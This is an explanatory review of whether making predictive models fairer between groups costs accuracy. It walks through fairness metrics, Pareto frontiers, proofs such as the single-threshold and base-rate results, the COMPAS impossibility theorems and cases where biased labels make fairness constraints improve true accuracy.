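# Fairness and accuracy in machine-learning models: when the tradeoff is real and when it comes from how it was tested

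## What the tradeoff claim says and how it is tested

Banks, courts, hospitals and schools use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial at home and who gets extra care. A predictive model is a program that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not yet know, such as whether that person will repay a loan. These models often make more mistakes about one group than another, or select one group far more often. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to measure and reduce these differences. Many of them believe there is a fairness-accuracy tradeoff, meaning that a model that is fairer between groups will be less accurate.

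*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy before testing it. No real model is perfect. Suppose the most accurate model available makes more mistakes about one group than about another, and nobody can make it more accurate for the first group. Then the only way to make the groups equal is to make the model less accurate for everyone else. This reasoning is correct, but it applies only to the most accurate model available, and an organisation may be using a much less accurate one. The argument also leaves open how much accuracy would be lost, and what "accurate" and "fair" mean.

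### Scores, labels and thresholds

A school district might have tutors for only some of its students and want to assign them to those who would otherwise drop out. It has records of past students' grades, absences and age, and of whether each student later dropped out. Whether a student dropped out is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The model gives each current student a score, which is higher if the student seems more likely to drop out. The district picks a threshold and assigns tutors to the students who score above it.

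*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors. Defendants with a score of 7 reoffend at twice the rate of those with a 3. A court might detain everyone above a single score, or it might use a different threshold for each group, such as detaining white defendants above 4 and Black defendants only above 6. Group-specific thresholds are among the simplest fairness interventions.

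Suppose the district tests its model on the records of 200 past students, 100 from each of two groups, and the model selects 60 of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out, model selected them | 30 | 10 |
| Dropped out, model missed them | 10 | 10 |
| Stayed in school, model selected them | 10 | 10 |
| Stayed in school, model left them out | 50 | 70 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of predictions that match the label, is 80% in both groups, so the model looks even-handed on that measure alone. Precision, the share of selected students who dropped out, is 75% in group A (30 of 40) and 50% in group B (10 of 20). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of dropouts whom the model selected, which is also 75% in group A and 50% in group B. The false positive rate,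 the share of students who stayed in school whom the model selected, is 17% in group A (10 of 60) and 12.5% in group B (10 of 80).

A fairness metric measures how differently a model treats or serves the groups. Demographic parity holds when the model selects the same share of each group; this model selects 40% of one group and 20% of the other, so it misses by 20 points. Equal opportunity holds when recall is the same in each group, and the model misses that by 25 points. Equalized odds holds when both recall and the false positive rate are the same in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro defined the last two metrics in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they wanted a metric that a perfect model would pass. A model that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds, but it would select 40 students from group A and 20 from group B, and so miss demographic parity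 by 20 points. The claim that fairness reduces accuracy therefore means something different for each metric, and anyone who makes it should say which metric they mean.

The appropriate metric depends on how the decision affects people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue for recall when a programme provides help, because unequal recall means that people in need have unequal chances of getting it. For punitive decisions such as denying bail, they think false positives matter more. They also point out that when a programme has a fixed number of places, overall precision, recall and accuracy move together. If the district has 60 tutors and replaces one wrongly selected student with a dropout it had missed, precision and recall both rise from 40 in 60 to 41 in 60, and accuracy rises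 from 160 in 200 to 162 in 200.

All of these numbers except demographic parity are calculated as if the label were true. For this reason, Cooper and Abrams (2021) describe accuracy as "label alignment" in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. Their example is American lending, where redlining led lenders to mark qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that learned to repeat the errors in such records would look accurate when tested against more of them. In other cases researchers use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for what they want to measure, such as health spending for health need or arrests for crime.

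### The pipeline

A score results from a series of choices, which researchers call the pipeline. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides the pipeline into seven steps, and the school district would have to make decisions at each. First, it judges whether a model is likely to do better than its counsellors already do. Second, it defines "students who need help" as something a computer can predict, and decides whether to predict it for seventh-graders or eleventh-graders. Third, it chooses whose records to collect. Fourth, it cleans those records, either removing students with missing grades or filling in the gaps, and this choice can noticeably change how a model treats different groups. Fifth, it picks a type of model, and sixth, the measures and the students to test it on. Finally, once the model is running, it decides whether counsellors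 may overrule the list and who checks for drift. Most fairness fixes change only one step, and Black and colleagues warn that a fix at the wrong step can itself create a tradeoff.

### The Pareto frontier and the choice of baseline

Cooper and Abrams explain tradeoffs with a company that builds cars and planes from a fixed amount of steel. If the company wastes no steel, it must build fewer cars to build more planes, but if it has been wasting steel, it can build more of both. The combinations that waste nothing form the Pareto frontier. For models, the frontier consists of those that nobody can improve on accuracy or fairness without making the other worse. A Pareto improvement makes at least one of the two better and neither worse, and it is possible only for a model off the frontier. Sometimes a single model is best on both, in which case the frontier is one point and there is no tradeoff.

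Otherwise it is a curve. In *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023), which uses equalized odds, the curve runs from the most accurate model to a completely fair one, and accuracy never rises along it. A completely fair model always exists, but it may be useless. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) notes that a model that decides at random is perfectly fair by almost any measure. The important question is how much accuracy falls as fairness increases.

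Economists sometimes measure accuracy separately for each group. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a policymaker who cares enough about the gap in errors between two groups may choose a model with a smaller gap even when another available model is more accurate for both groups. This conflict disappears if every model on the accuracy frontier already has equal errors in the two groups.

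An invented example shows how much depends on the baseline, which is the model or practice a new model is compared with. The gap in this example could be a difference in recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| System in use | 70% | 20 points |
| Best new model | 80% | 12 points |
| Same new model under a fairness constraint | 78% | 4 points |

A researcher who compares the two new models will report that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by 2 points. A manager who compares the constrained model with the system in use will report that accuracy rose by 8 points while the gap shrank by 16. Both are right about the same model. If no other available model beats either of the new ones, both lie on the frontier and the tradeoff between them is real. The system in use lies well inside the frontier. The manager should not credit the constraint with the gain in accuracy,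 because the better model added 10 points and the constraint took away 2. The better model and the constraint each narrowed the gap by 8 points. As Cooper and Abrams observe about this literature generally, the tradeoff could just as well be described as a loss of fairness, in which the last 2 points of accuracy widen the gap by 8 points.

In real comparisons too, the accuracy lost to fairness can look sizeable, small or absent, depending on the baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces a fairness-constrained model for data in tables. Its accuracy is 5.3% lower than that of the strongest baseline, a large pretrained model, and 2% lower than that of XGB, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Compared with logistic regression, the simplest of the three, it is 0.1% more accurate and 27–31% fairer, depending on the metric.

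Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that much research on fairness methods had relied on unequal comparisons. Hundreds of papers had offered improvements on group-specific thresholds, but many of the new methods started from better underlying models. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models and removed any fairness adjustment from each to see how accurate it would have been without one, so that they could compare the methods on equal terms. On the US census data that made up most of their tests, they took the most accurate model for each task and varied its thresholds by group. The resulting tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy were as good as or better than those from everything else they tried. Greater fairness still meant lower accuracy, but some of the apparent progress in reducing that tradeoff had come from better prediction.

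### Three claims under one name

People who assert or deny "the tradeoff" may be disagreeing about whether it exists on the frontier, whether it is large, or whether a given organisation faces it now. Each question needs different evidence.

A proof can establish that a tradeoff exists because it can cover every possible decision rule, including those nobody has built. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the rule that best serves public safety uses one threshold for everybody, while the best rule under each of several fairness metrics uses different thresholds for different races. Satisfying those metrics therefore generally reduces public safety. A frontier drawn from data is weaker evidence because it contains only models that somebody tried. Gains in both fairness and accuracy over a system in use are hardly evidence about whether a tradeoff exists. Smith and colleagues, who found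 such gains in property taxation, say a tradeoff might appear if the starting point were much better.

A proof that a tradeoff exists doesn't establish its size, which may be too small to notice and has to be measured on public datasets or an agency's own records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tradeoff can be large. Rodolfa and colleagues looked at four problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing, and found no difference in precision above one percentage point. Both results can be right, because the Florida analysis weighed public safety against constraints such as equal detention rates, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall in programmes with a fixed number of places. The size also varies under a single method. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports a tradeoff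 on every dataset it tests, but its severity depends on the dataset and on how far the ordinary model was from fair.

Whether an organisation currently faces a tradeoff depends on the system it already has, so the evidence has to include that system. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides a statistical test that compares the existing system with a candidate model. The analyst splits the records at random, builds the candidate on one part, and checks on the other whether it is more accurate than the existing system for each of two groups and, at the same time, has a smaller gap between them. One lucky split could produce a false success, so the analyst repeats the process with new random splits and uses the median result.

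They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to pick 3% of its patients for a care programme, using data on 48,784 people. They measured accuracy as the average number of active chronic conditions the selected patients had the next year, and the gap as the difference in that average between Black and white patients. On the first of seven splits, the candidate raised the average from 6.33 to 7.44 for Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for white patients, which narrowed the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. Overall, the data supported cutting the gap by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

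However, the result depends on how accuracy is measured. The candidate models were trained to predict health conditions, while the hospital's algorithm was trained to predict costs. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by costs, the test did not establish an improvement. Such a result would not prove that the hospital's algorithm could not be improved, because a better search might still find a better model.

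### Who holds that the tradeoff is general

Cooper and Abrams found that papers in this area routinely call the tradeoff "inherent" or "unavoidable", mostly based on experiments. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, makes the broadest recent claim, that overall performance and equality between groups conflict wherever even the best possible rule makes errors. The bound behind this claim implies no tradeoff when both groups are equally hard to predict. Other papers build the assumption of a tradeoff into their methods. Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, fit a simple classifier with a setting that ranges from one set of estimates for everyone to separate estimates for each group. They describe moving towards separate estimates as gaining accuracy at the risk of fairness, but on two of their three datasets accuracy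 fell with separate estimates, from 82% to 77% and from 64% to 62%.

Rodolfa and colleagues and Smith and colleagues, the main dissenters, accept that the best achievable accuracy can fall as a model is made fairer. They mostly dispute the size of that loss and its present relevance. Cooper and Abrams object to an earlier step, the choice to set fairness against accuracy in an optimisation problem, which they say hides the cases where the two agree. The redlined loan records are such a case, because correcting them would make the model fairer and, judged by who actually repays, more accurate.

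## Proofs that fairness must cost accuracy

The optimisation problem that Cooper and Abrams object to also gives the simplest proof of a tradeoff. The cheapest direct flight to Lisbon may cost the same as the cheapest flight overall, but it can't cost less, because the overall search includes direct flights. Choosing a model works the same way. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, compare the best classifier (a model that gives yes-or-no answers) with the best one that reaches some minimum level of fairness, and define the cost of fairness as the difference in performance. Any classifier that meets a strict requirement also meets every looser one, so tightening the requirement only removes candidates, and the cost can stay at zero or rise but can't fall.

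The proof is short because it doesn't rely on anything specific to fairness. It would work equally well for a rule limiting a model to five facts about each person.

The proof applies only if the best fair model and the best model of any kind are chosen from the same set of candidate models, using the same people, the same facts about them, the same label and the same measure of accuracy. If the school district from the earlier example starts recording why students are absent, it can build models that were not in the original set. The best fair model on the new records may then be more accurate than the best model of any kind on the old ones. Smith and colleagues point to researchers who improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had. A wrong label causes a different problem, because the proof then concerns how well a model matches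 the wrong records.

The proof is also about the best model for a whole population, but analysts have only a sample. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note that drawing the exact frontier would require knowing the full distribution of the data. They calculate how far a model built from limited records can fall short of that frontier, and find that the shortfall affects the groups unequally. In a related result, Than proves that even when a perfect model exists, chance differences in which records a learner sees can, in the worst case, leave one group with much larger errors. That disparity comes from the sample, since the perfect model would make no errors about anyone.

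### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out what the best rule looks like when a court decides whom to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything the court knows. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a defendant then brings an expected benefit of p − c, and the value of a whole policy is

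average over all defendants of d × (p − c),

where d is 1 for a defendant whom the court detains and 0 for one whom it releases. The court does best by detaining everyone whose p is above c and nobody else. Race appears nowhere in the formula, so the best threshold is the same for everybody.

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of each group. Its best option is to detain the riskiest people in each group until it reaches that share. The cut-offs will differ unless the two groups have the same distribution of risk. In one of the paper's examples, the court detains Black defendants with a risk of at least 20% and white defendants with a risk of at least 10%. It would then release a Black defendant with a risk of 18% and jail a white defendant with a risk of 12%. Swapping 100 such pairs would prevent about six violent crimes without changing the size of the jail population. The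 parity rule forbids all such swaps, and the loss in public safety is the total number of crimes they would have prevented.

The proof for equal false positive rates starts with any rule that jails some lower-risk members of a group while releasing higher-risk members of the same group. The court could release some of the lower-risk people and jail higher-risk people in their place. Lower-risk people are more likely to be harmless, so each release lowers the false positive rate by more than each new detention raises it. The court can therefore detain more people than it releases, preventing more crime without changing the false positive rate. It can keep improving the rule this way until each group has a single risk threshold for detention, and those thresholds will generally differ between groups.

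The theorem assumes that the court knows each defendant's true risk and considers only immediate costs and benefits. It also assumes that all violent crimes are equally costly and all detentions are equally costly, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that relaxing this changes little. The theorem can apply even when two groups have the same average risk. If one group has more people at the high end, a court that uses a single high threshold will detain more of that group.

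To estimate how large the loss might be, the researchers used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS. The estimates come from a new model that the researchers trained on these records, without race, though they are often attributed to COMPAS. The model predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers split the records at random 100 times, each time setting the thresholds on 70% of defendants and measuring the results on the other 30%. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had scored as medium or high risk.

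| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

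These are estimates for one county and one detention rate. The percentages are relative, so a 9% increase means nine extra crimes for every hundred that released defendants would have committed anyway. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, because police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent offences than for minor ones. They suggest several ways to ease the conflict, such as collecting more data or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, each of which changes something the theorem holds fixed.

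Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the theorem to the whole Pareto frontier, including rules that are only partly fair, and to a wide range of metrics based on how much decisions help or harm each group on average. They prove that every rule on the frontier uses a cut-off within each group. The frontier's position depends on the population, the metric and what the decision-maker values, not on whether a programmer adjusts the data, the training or the thresholds. In one of their examples, a training method with no access to group membership still ended up applying different thresholds to the two groups.

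Some of these cut-offs are reversed, so the best rule under the constraint selects the people least likely to have the outcome. This can happen when the constraint is equal precision across groups. Suppose 90% of applicants in group A would repay a loan, and the bank has to match group B's precision of 80%. Approving the strongest applicants in group A always gives a precision of at least 90%. To lower it to 80%, the bank has to turn away good applicants and approve weaker ones. A policymaker who saw that rule written out might well decide that precision was the wrong metric.

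Because the frontier doesn't depend on the technique, researchers can estimate it separately and see how close existing methods come to it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) does this on real datasets, using labels that record how likely each person is to have the outcome instead of a plain yes or no. The best achievable tradeoff it estimates is milder than the tradeoffs several recent methods produced, so part of the accuracy those methods lose seems to come from the methods themselves.

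### How closely the outcome tracks the group

The single-threshold theorem shows why fairness usually reduces accuracy, and Menon and Williamson explain what determines the size of the loss. A fairness requirement doesn't reduce accuracy unless it is stricter than what the best unconstrained classifier already meets. How fair that classifier is depends on how closely the outcome is linked with group membership. In their example, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, everyone above 0 has the outcome, and everyone above some point t belongs to the group of interest. If t is 0, the outcome and the group are the same thing, and an accurate classifier must select all of one group and none of the other. If t is 0.5, the accurate classifier selects all of one group and a third of the other. The further t is from 0, the fairer a classifier can be without losing accuracy.

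Beyond the level of fairness that can be reached without losing accuracy, the loss depends on whose decisions change. The loss from each changed decision is proportional to the distance between that person's probability of having the outcome and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, reversing the decision about someone with a 52% probability raises the expected number of errors by 0.04, from 0.48 to 0.52. Reversing the decision about someone with a 90% probability adds 0.8 expected errors, as much as twenty reversals at 52%. If a dataset has many people near the cut-off, its tradeoff can be real but too small to notice.

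### The base-rate bound

Calculating that cost takes detailed knowledge of the data. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, found a limit for demographic parity that can be calculated from the two base rates alone.

Take a group in which 50% of people have the outcome, and suppose a model selects 35% of the group. However well it chooses, it must miss at least 15% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and the share that the model selects. Under demographic parity the model selects the same share, s, of both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, then

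error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |50% − s| + |s − 20%| ≥ 30%.

The last step holds because the distances from s to 50 and from s to 20 always add up to at least 30. If the groups are the same size, the average error rate is therefore at least 15% for every possible model. The choice of s affects how the errors are divided between the groups. Selecting 35% of each group can give both an error rate of 15%, while selecting 20% of each can give group A an error rate of 30% and group B an error rate of zero.

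The bound gives each group's error rate equal weight, whatever the group's size, so a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If group B is a tenth of the population, a model could select 50% of each group, make no errors about group A and be wrong about 30% of group B, yet have an overall error rate of 3%. Relaxing the requirement lowers the bound by one point for each point of difference allowed between the selection rates. If the model may select one group at a rate 20 points higher than the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 10% instead of 30%.

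Any real model makes errors for other reasons too, so the bound may not be what limits it. In their own experiment, for example, Zhao and Gordon predicted which adults in 1994 US census data earned at least $50,000, with base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network alongside a second network that predicted each person's gender from the features the first had learned, and they penalised the first network when those predictions were correct. They then increased the penalty's weight.

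| Weight on the penalty | Overall error rate | Men's and women's error rates added together | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Errors rose as the gap narrowed, and Zhao and Gordon present this as consistent with their theorem. But the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7-point difference in base rates, so the bound did not force any of the increase. A weight of 5 removed most of the selection gap and lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. Demographic parity can't account for most of that further loss, because the network with a weight of 5 came almost as close to parity with far fewer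 errors.

### The metric decides whether a conflict is built in

The bound applies to demographic parity. It can't apply to every metric, since a perfect model already meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. In the school district, a perfect model would select 40 students from group A and 20 from group B. To meet demographic parity, the district could, for example, select 30 students from each group. It would then miss ten dropouts in group A and assign tutors to ten students in group B who didn't need them. The error rate would be 10% in each group, the lowest the bound allows. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) likewise proves that, when base rates differ, no model above a certain accuracy can select both groups at the same rate.

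Equalized odds can still reduce the accuracy of a model that makes mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that means the same thing in both groups. Using separate thresholds to equalise the error rates lowers accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. In the group with the lower base rate, precision (the share of selected people who are true positives) falls from 68.5% to 53.9%. This loss occurs only because the score is imperfect, whereas under demographic parity a perfect model has the most accuracy to lose.

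Whether a tradeoff is unavoidable depends on the fairness metric. If the metric is demographic parity and the base rates differ, a model that satisfies it cannot, by definition, be perfectly accurate, and better data won't change that unless it changes the base rates. If the metric is equal opportunity, the tradeoff depends on how well anyone can currently predict the outcome.

### Conflicts between fairness metrics

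Two well-known theorems about COMPAS concern a different conflict, between one fairness metric and another. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with high-risk labels reoffended at similar rates in both groups, which is to say that precision was about equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

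false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall.

If a classifier has the same precision and recall in two groups, its false positive rate can be the same in both only if their base rates are too. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A classifier with 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups would therefore have a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

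Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They start with calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome, in each group. They also want people who have the outcome to get the same average score whichever group they are in, and the same for people who don't have it. Call these two averages y and x. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate p, so

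p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

If y and x are the same for both groups, this equation can hold for two different base rates only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score is perfect.

The conflict in these theorems is between different fairness criteria, not between fairness and accuracy. Making COMPAS less accurate would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. People who cite the theorems as proof that fairness reduces accuracy therefore need a further argument.

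Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, supply one version of that step. They consider demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, each in a form that applies to scores, and show that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one satisfies any two of them. They then prove a bound for decisions that come close:

base-rate gap × (recall − false positive rate) ≤ selection-rate gap + error-rate gap.

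The error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in recall and in the false positive rate. Recall minus the false positive rate measures how well the decisions separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the error-rate gap and the gap in selection rates must add up to at least 18 points. A designer can shift the 18 points from one gap to the other, but can lower the total below 18 only by accepting worse predictions.

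Smola and Smola tested this on two sets of census income data and the COMPAS data. Most of the models they trained on "fair features", which are meant to hide group membership, had much less predictive power than the bound allows, so those methods lost more of it than necessary. Equalising error rates exactly did not reduce predictive power in the group that was harder to predict, on any of the 30 combinations of dataset and random split. All of the loss was in the group that was easier to predict. It is debatable whether that counts as fairness, since on this measure nobody in the harder group is better off.

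These impossibility results are weaker in practice than they sound, because hardly anyone needs exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which slightly loosening the requirements left many models approximately fair on metrics that conflict in theory. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites similar findings and adds that such models tend to be easier to find when predictions are better. Kleinberg and colleagues did prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. But "nearly" can be quite loose at the tolerances people accept in practice. *An Accounting Identity* also gives a counterexample showing that the impossibility need not hold for outcomes that aren't yes-or-no, such as income or length of hospital stay.

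The theorems also take the base rates as given. This is reasonable for a diagnosis that is already settled when the model runs, but less so for loans or crime, where people may act differently because of how they expect to be judged. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets behaviour respond to the classifier, so the base rates depend partly on the decision rule. Equal error rates and equal precision can then hold together, even with imperfect predictions.

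## Proofs that fairness can be free or raise accuracy

The proofs that fairness lowers accuracy assume that the labels are correct, that the records describe the people the model will be used on, and that nobody can collect more information about those people. Other researchers have shown that when one of these assumptions is false, a fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy in some cases and increases it in others.

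### Wrong labels

Suppose an employer has records on two groups of past applicants, A and B, with 100 people in each. Half of each group was qualified, but managers marked 15 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. The records therefore show 50 qualified people in group A and 35 in group B.

| Model | Selected in A | Selected in B | Accuracy on the records | Share of people it is right about |
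|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 | 35 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 50 | 50 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Selects 35 qualified people from each group | 35 | 35 | 92.5% | 85% |

Selecting the 50 qualified people in each group raises accuracy from 92.5% to 100%, measured by who is really qualified. An analyst who has only the records will instead conclude that equal selection rates lower accuracy from 100% to 92.5%. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound. With recorded base rates of 50% and 35%, any model that selects both groups at the same rate must get at least 7.5% of these records wrong, and the correct model gets exactly 7.5% wrong.

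Demographic parity doesn't single out the correct model, though. Selecting 35 people from each group looks just as accurate on the records but turns away 30 qualified people. A constraint helps only if, among the models that satisfy it, the one that looks most accurate on the faulty records is also the correct model.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when fairness constraints can improve accuracy. In their model, groups A and B have the same base rate, and the best possible classifier makes errors at random and equally often in both. The records of group B can have under-representation, where some qualified people are missing, or labelling bias, where some qualified people are recorded as unqualified. Every qualified person in group B has the same chance of being left out or mislabelled, whatever their other characteristics.

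In a hypothetical pool of 300 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, half of each group is qualified. The best classifier selects half of each group and classifies 80% of applicants correctly. Managers have recorded 60% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. Of the 50 people the best classifier would select from group B, 40 are qualified, but the records show only 16 as qualified. A model trained to match the records therefore does best by rejecting everyone in group B.

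Equal opportunity rules out rejecting everyone in group B unless the model also rejects every qualified person in group A, because recall must be equal in the two groups. Rejecting everyone in both groups would avoid 18 apparent errors in group B but add 90 in group A. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity because the mislabelling was random. It selects 16 of the 20 people in group B whom the records still show as qualified, which is the same 80% recall as in group A.

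| Model | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 80% | 72.5% |
| Most accurate on the records with equal opportunity | 75.5% | 80% |

The theorem has two conditions. Let r be group B's share of the population, e the best classifier's error rate, and m the share of group B's qualified people whom the records mislabel. If nobody is missing from the records, the first condition is

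(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e) > 0.

This means that, counting both groups together, most of the people the best classifier would select must be recorded as qualified. In the example, 136 of 200 are, and the left side is 0.36. If this condition fails, rejecting everyone becomes the most accurate way to equalise recall. The other condition requires that most of the people the best classifier would reject be recorded as unqualified. If that fails, accepting everyone becomes the most accurate way. When group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong about less than a third of people, both conditions hold however many qualified people the records omit or mislabel, as long as some remain.

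The result assumes unlimited data, and other fairness constraints do less well.

| Fault in group B's records | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people missing | Recovers the best classifier | Recovers it | Recovers it |
| Qualified people mislabelled | Recovers it | Fails | Recovers it |
| Both | Recovers it | Fails | Can fail |

Equalized odds fails because when the model correctly selects a qualified person who was mislabelled as unqualified, the selection counts as a false positive. In the example, the best classifier's false positive rate, measured against the recorded labels, is 20% in group A and 42.5% in group B, so the constraint excludes it. Reweighting gives more weight in training to each person in group B who is recorded as qualified.

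Demographic parity fails when qualified people are missing from the data. If half of group B's qualified people are missing, a perfect model would select a third of the people who remain in group B and half of those in group A, which breaks parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives the exact conditions under which demographic parity does recover the best classifier. It also proves that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and extends the result to cases where some people are harder to predict than others.

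Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) support the part of the argument about ordinary training. Mislabelling positive cases in the disadvantaged group lowered the models' recall for that group, and it affected equal opportunity much more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that mislabelling is random. In the employer example, a model could copy the records only if something in the applicants' files, such as a gap in employment, revealed which qualified people the managers would reject. That model would find everyone the records show as qualified, in both groups, so it would already satisfy equal opportunity on the records and the constraint would change nothing.

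### The same models scored against true labels

Testing the effect of wrong labels requires data for which the correct labels are also known, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, made their own. They generated one dataset from scratch and made another from the COMPAS data by treating the recorded reoffending as true and adding label errors that depended on group. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall, and fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates.

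When the researchers made the true base rates equal, fairer classifiers were often less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when scored against the true labels. This advantage grew as the researchers added more label errors. When they left the real group differences in the COMPAS data, fairness lowered true accuracy if there were few label errors and raised it only once there were enough of them.

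The employer example has a similar turning point. Suppose nobody knows which of the 15 disputed applicants in group B are qualified. Rejecting all 15 misjudges those who are qualified, and selecting all 15 misjudges those who aren't. Equal selection rates therefore improve accuracy if at least eight of the 15 are qualified and reduce it otherwise. For equal selection rates to improve accuracy, bias against group B has to account for more than half of the recorded difference.

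### Records with the wrong mix of people

Fairness can also appear to reduce accuracy because the test data contain too few people from one group. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong for 5% of group A and 25% of group B, while a fairer model is wrong for 10% and 15%. If group B makes up a tenth of the test data, the fairer model has a higher overall error rate, 10.5% against 7%. But if half of the people the organisation serves are in group B, the fairer model makes fewer errors among them overall, 12.5% against 15%.

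*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) studies this situation, in which the labels are correct but the group proportions are wrong. Whether fairness appears to help or harm accuracy can depend on whether the proportions were corrected before the comparison. An organisation that knows the right proportions can weight its data to match them, and may then find a better model than either of the two above. A fairness constraint is a less direct way to make the same correction, and it doesn't always work. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues derive the conditions under which enforcing fairness produces the best model for the people it will serve, and describe cases in which it makes predictions for them worse.

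Wick and colleagues saw such harm in their simulations, where they removed positive cases in one group from the training data but not from the test data. Two of their fair methods, which equalised selection using the skewed training data, overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Both methods also lost accuracy as the skew grew, even when scored against the true labels. A method that equalised predictions on a separate, unlabelled set of people stayed fair and accurate, but that set did not have the skew. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption of a skew-free set a critical limitation.

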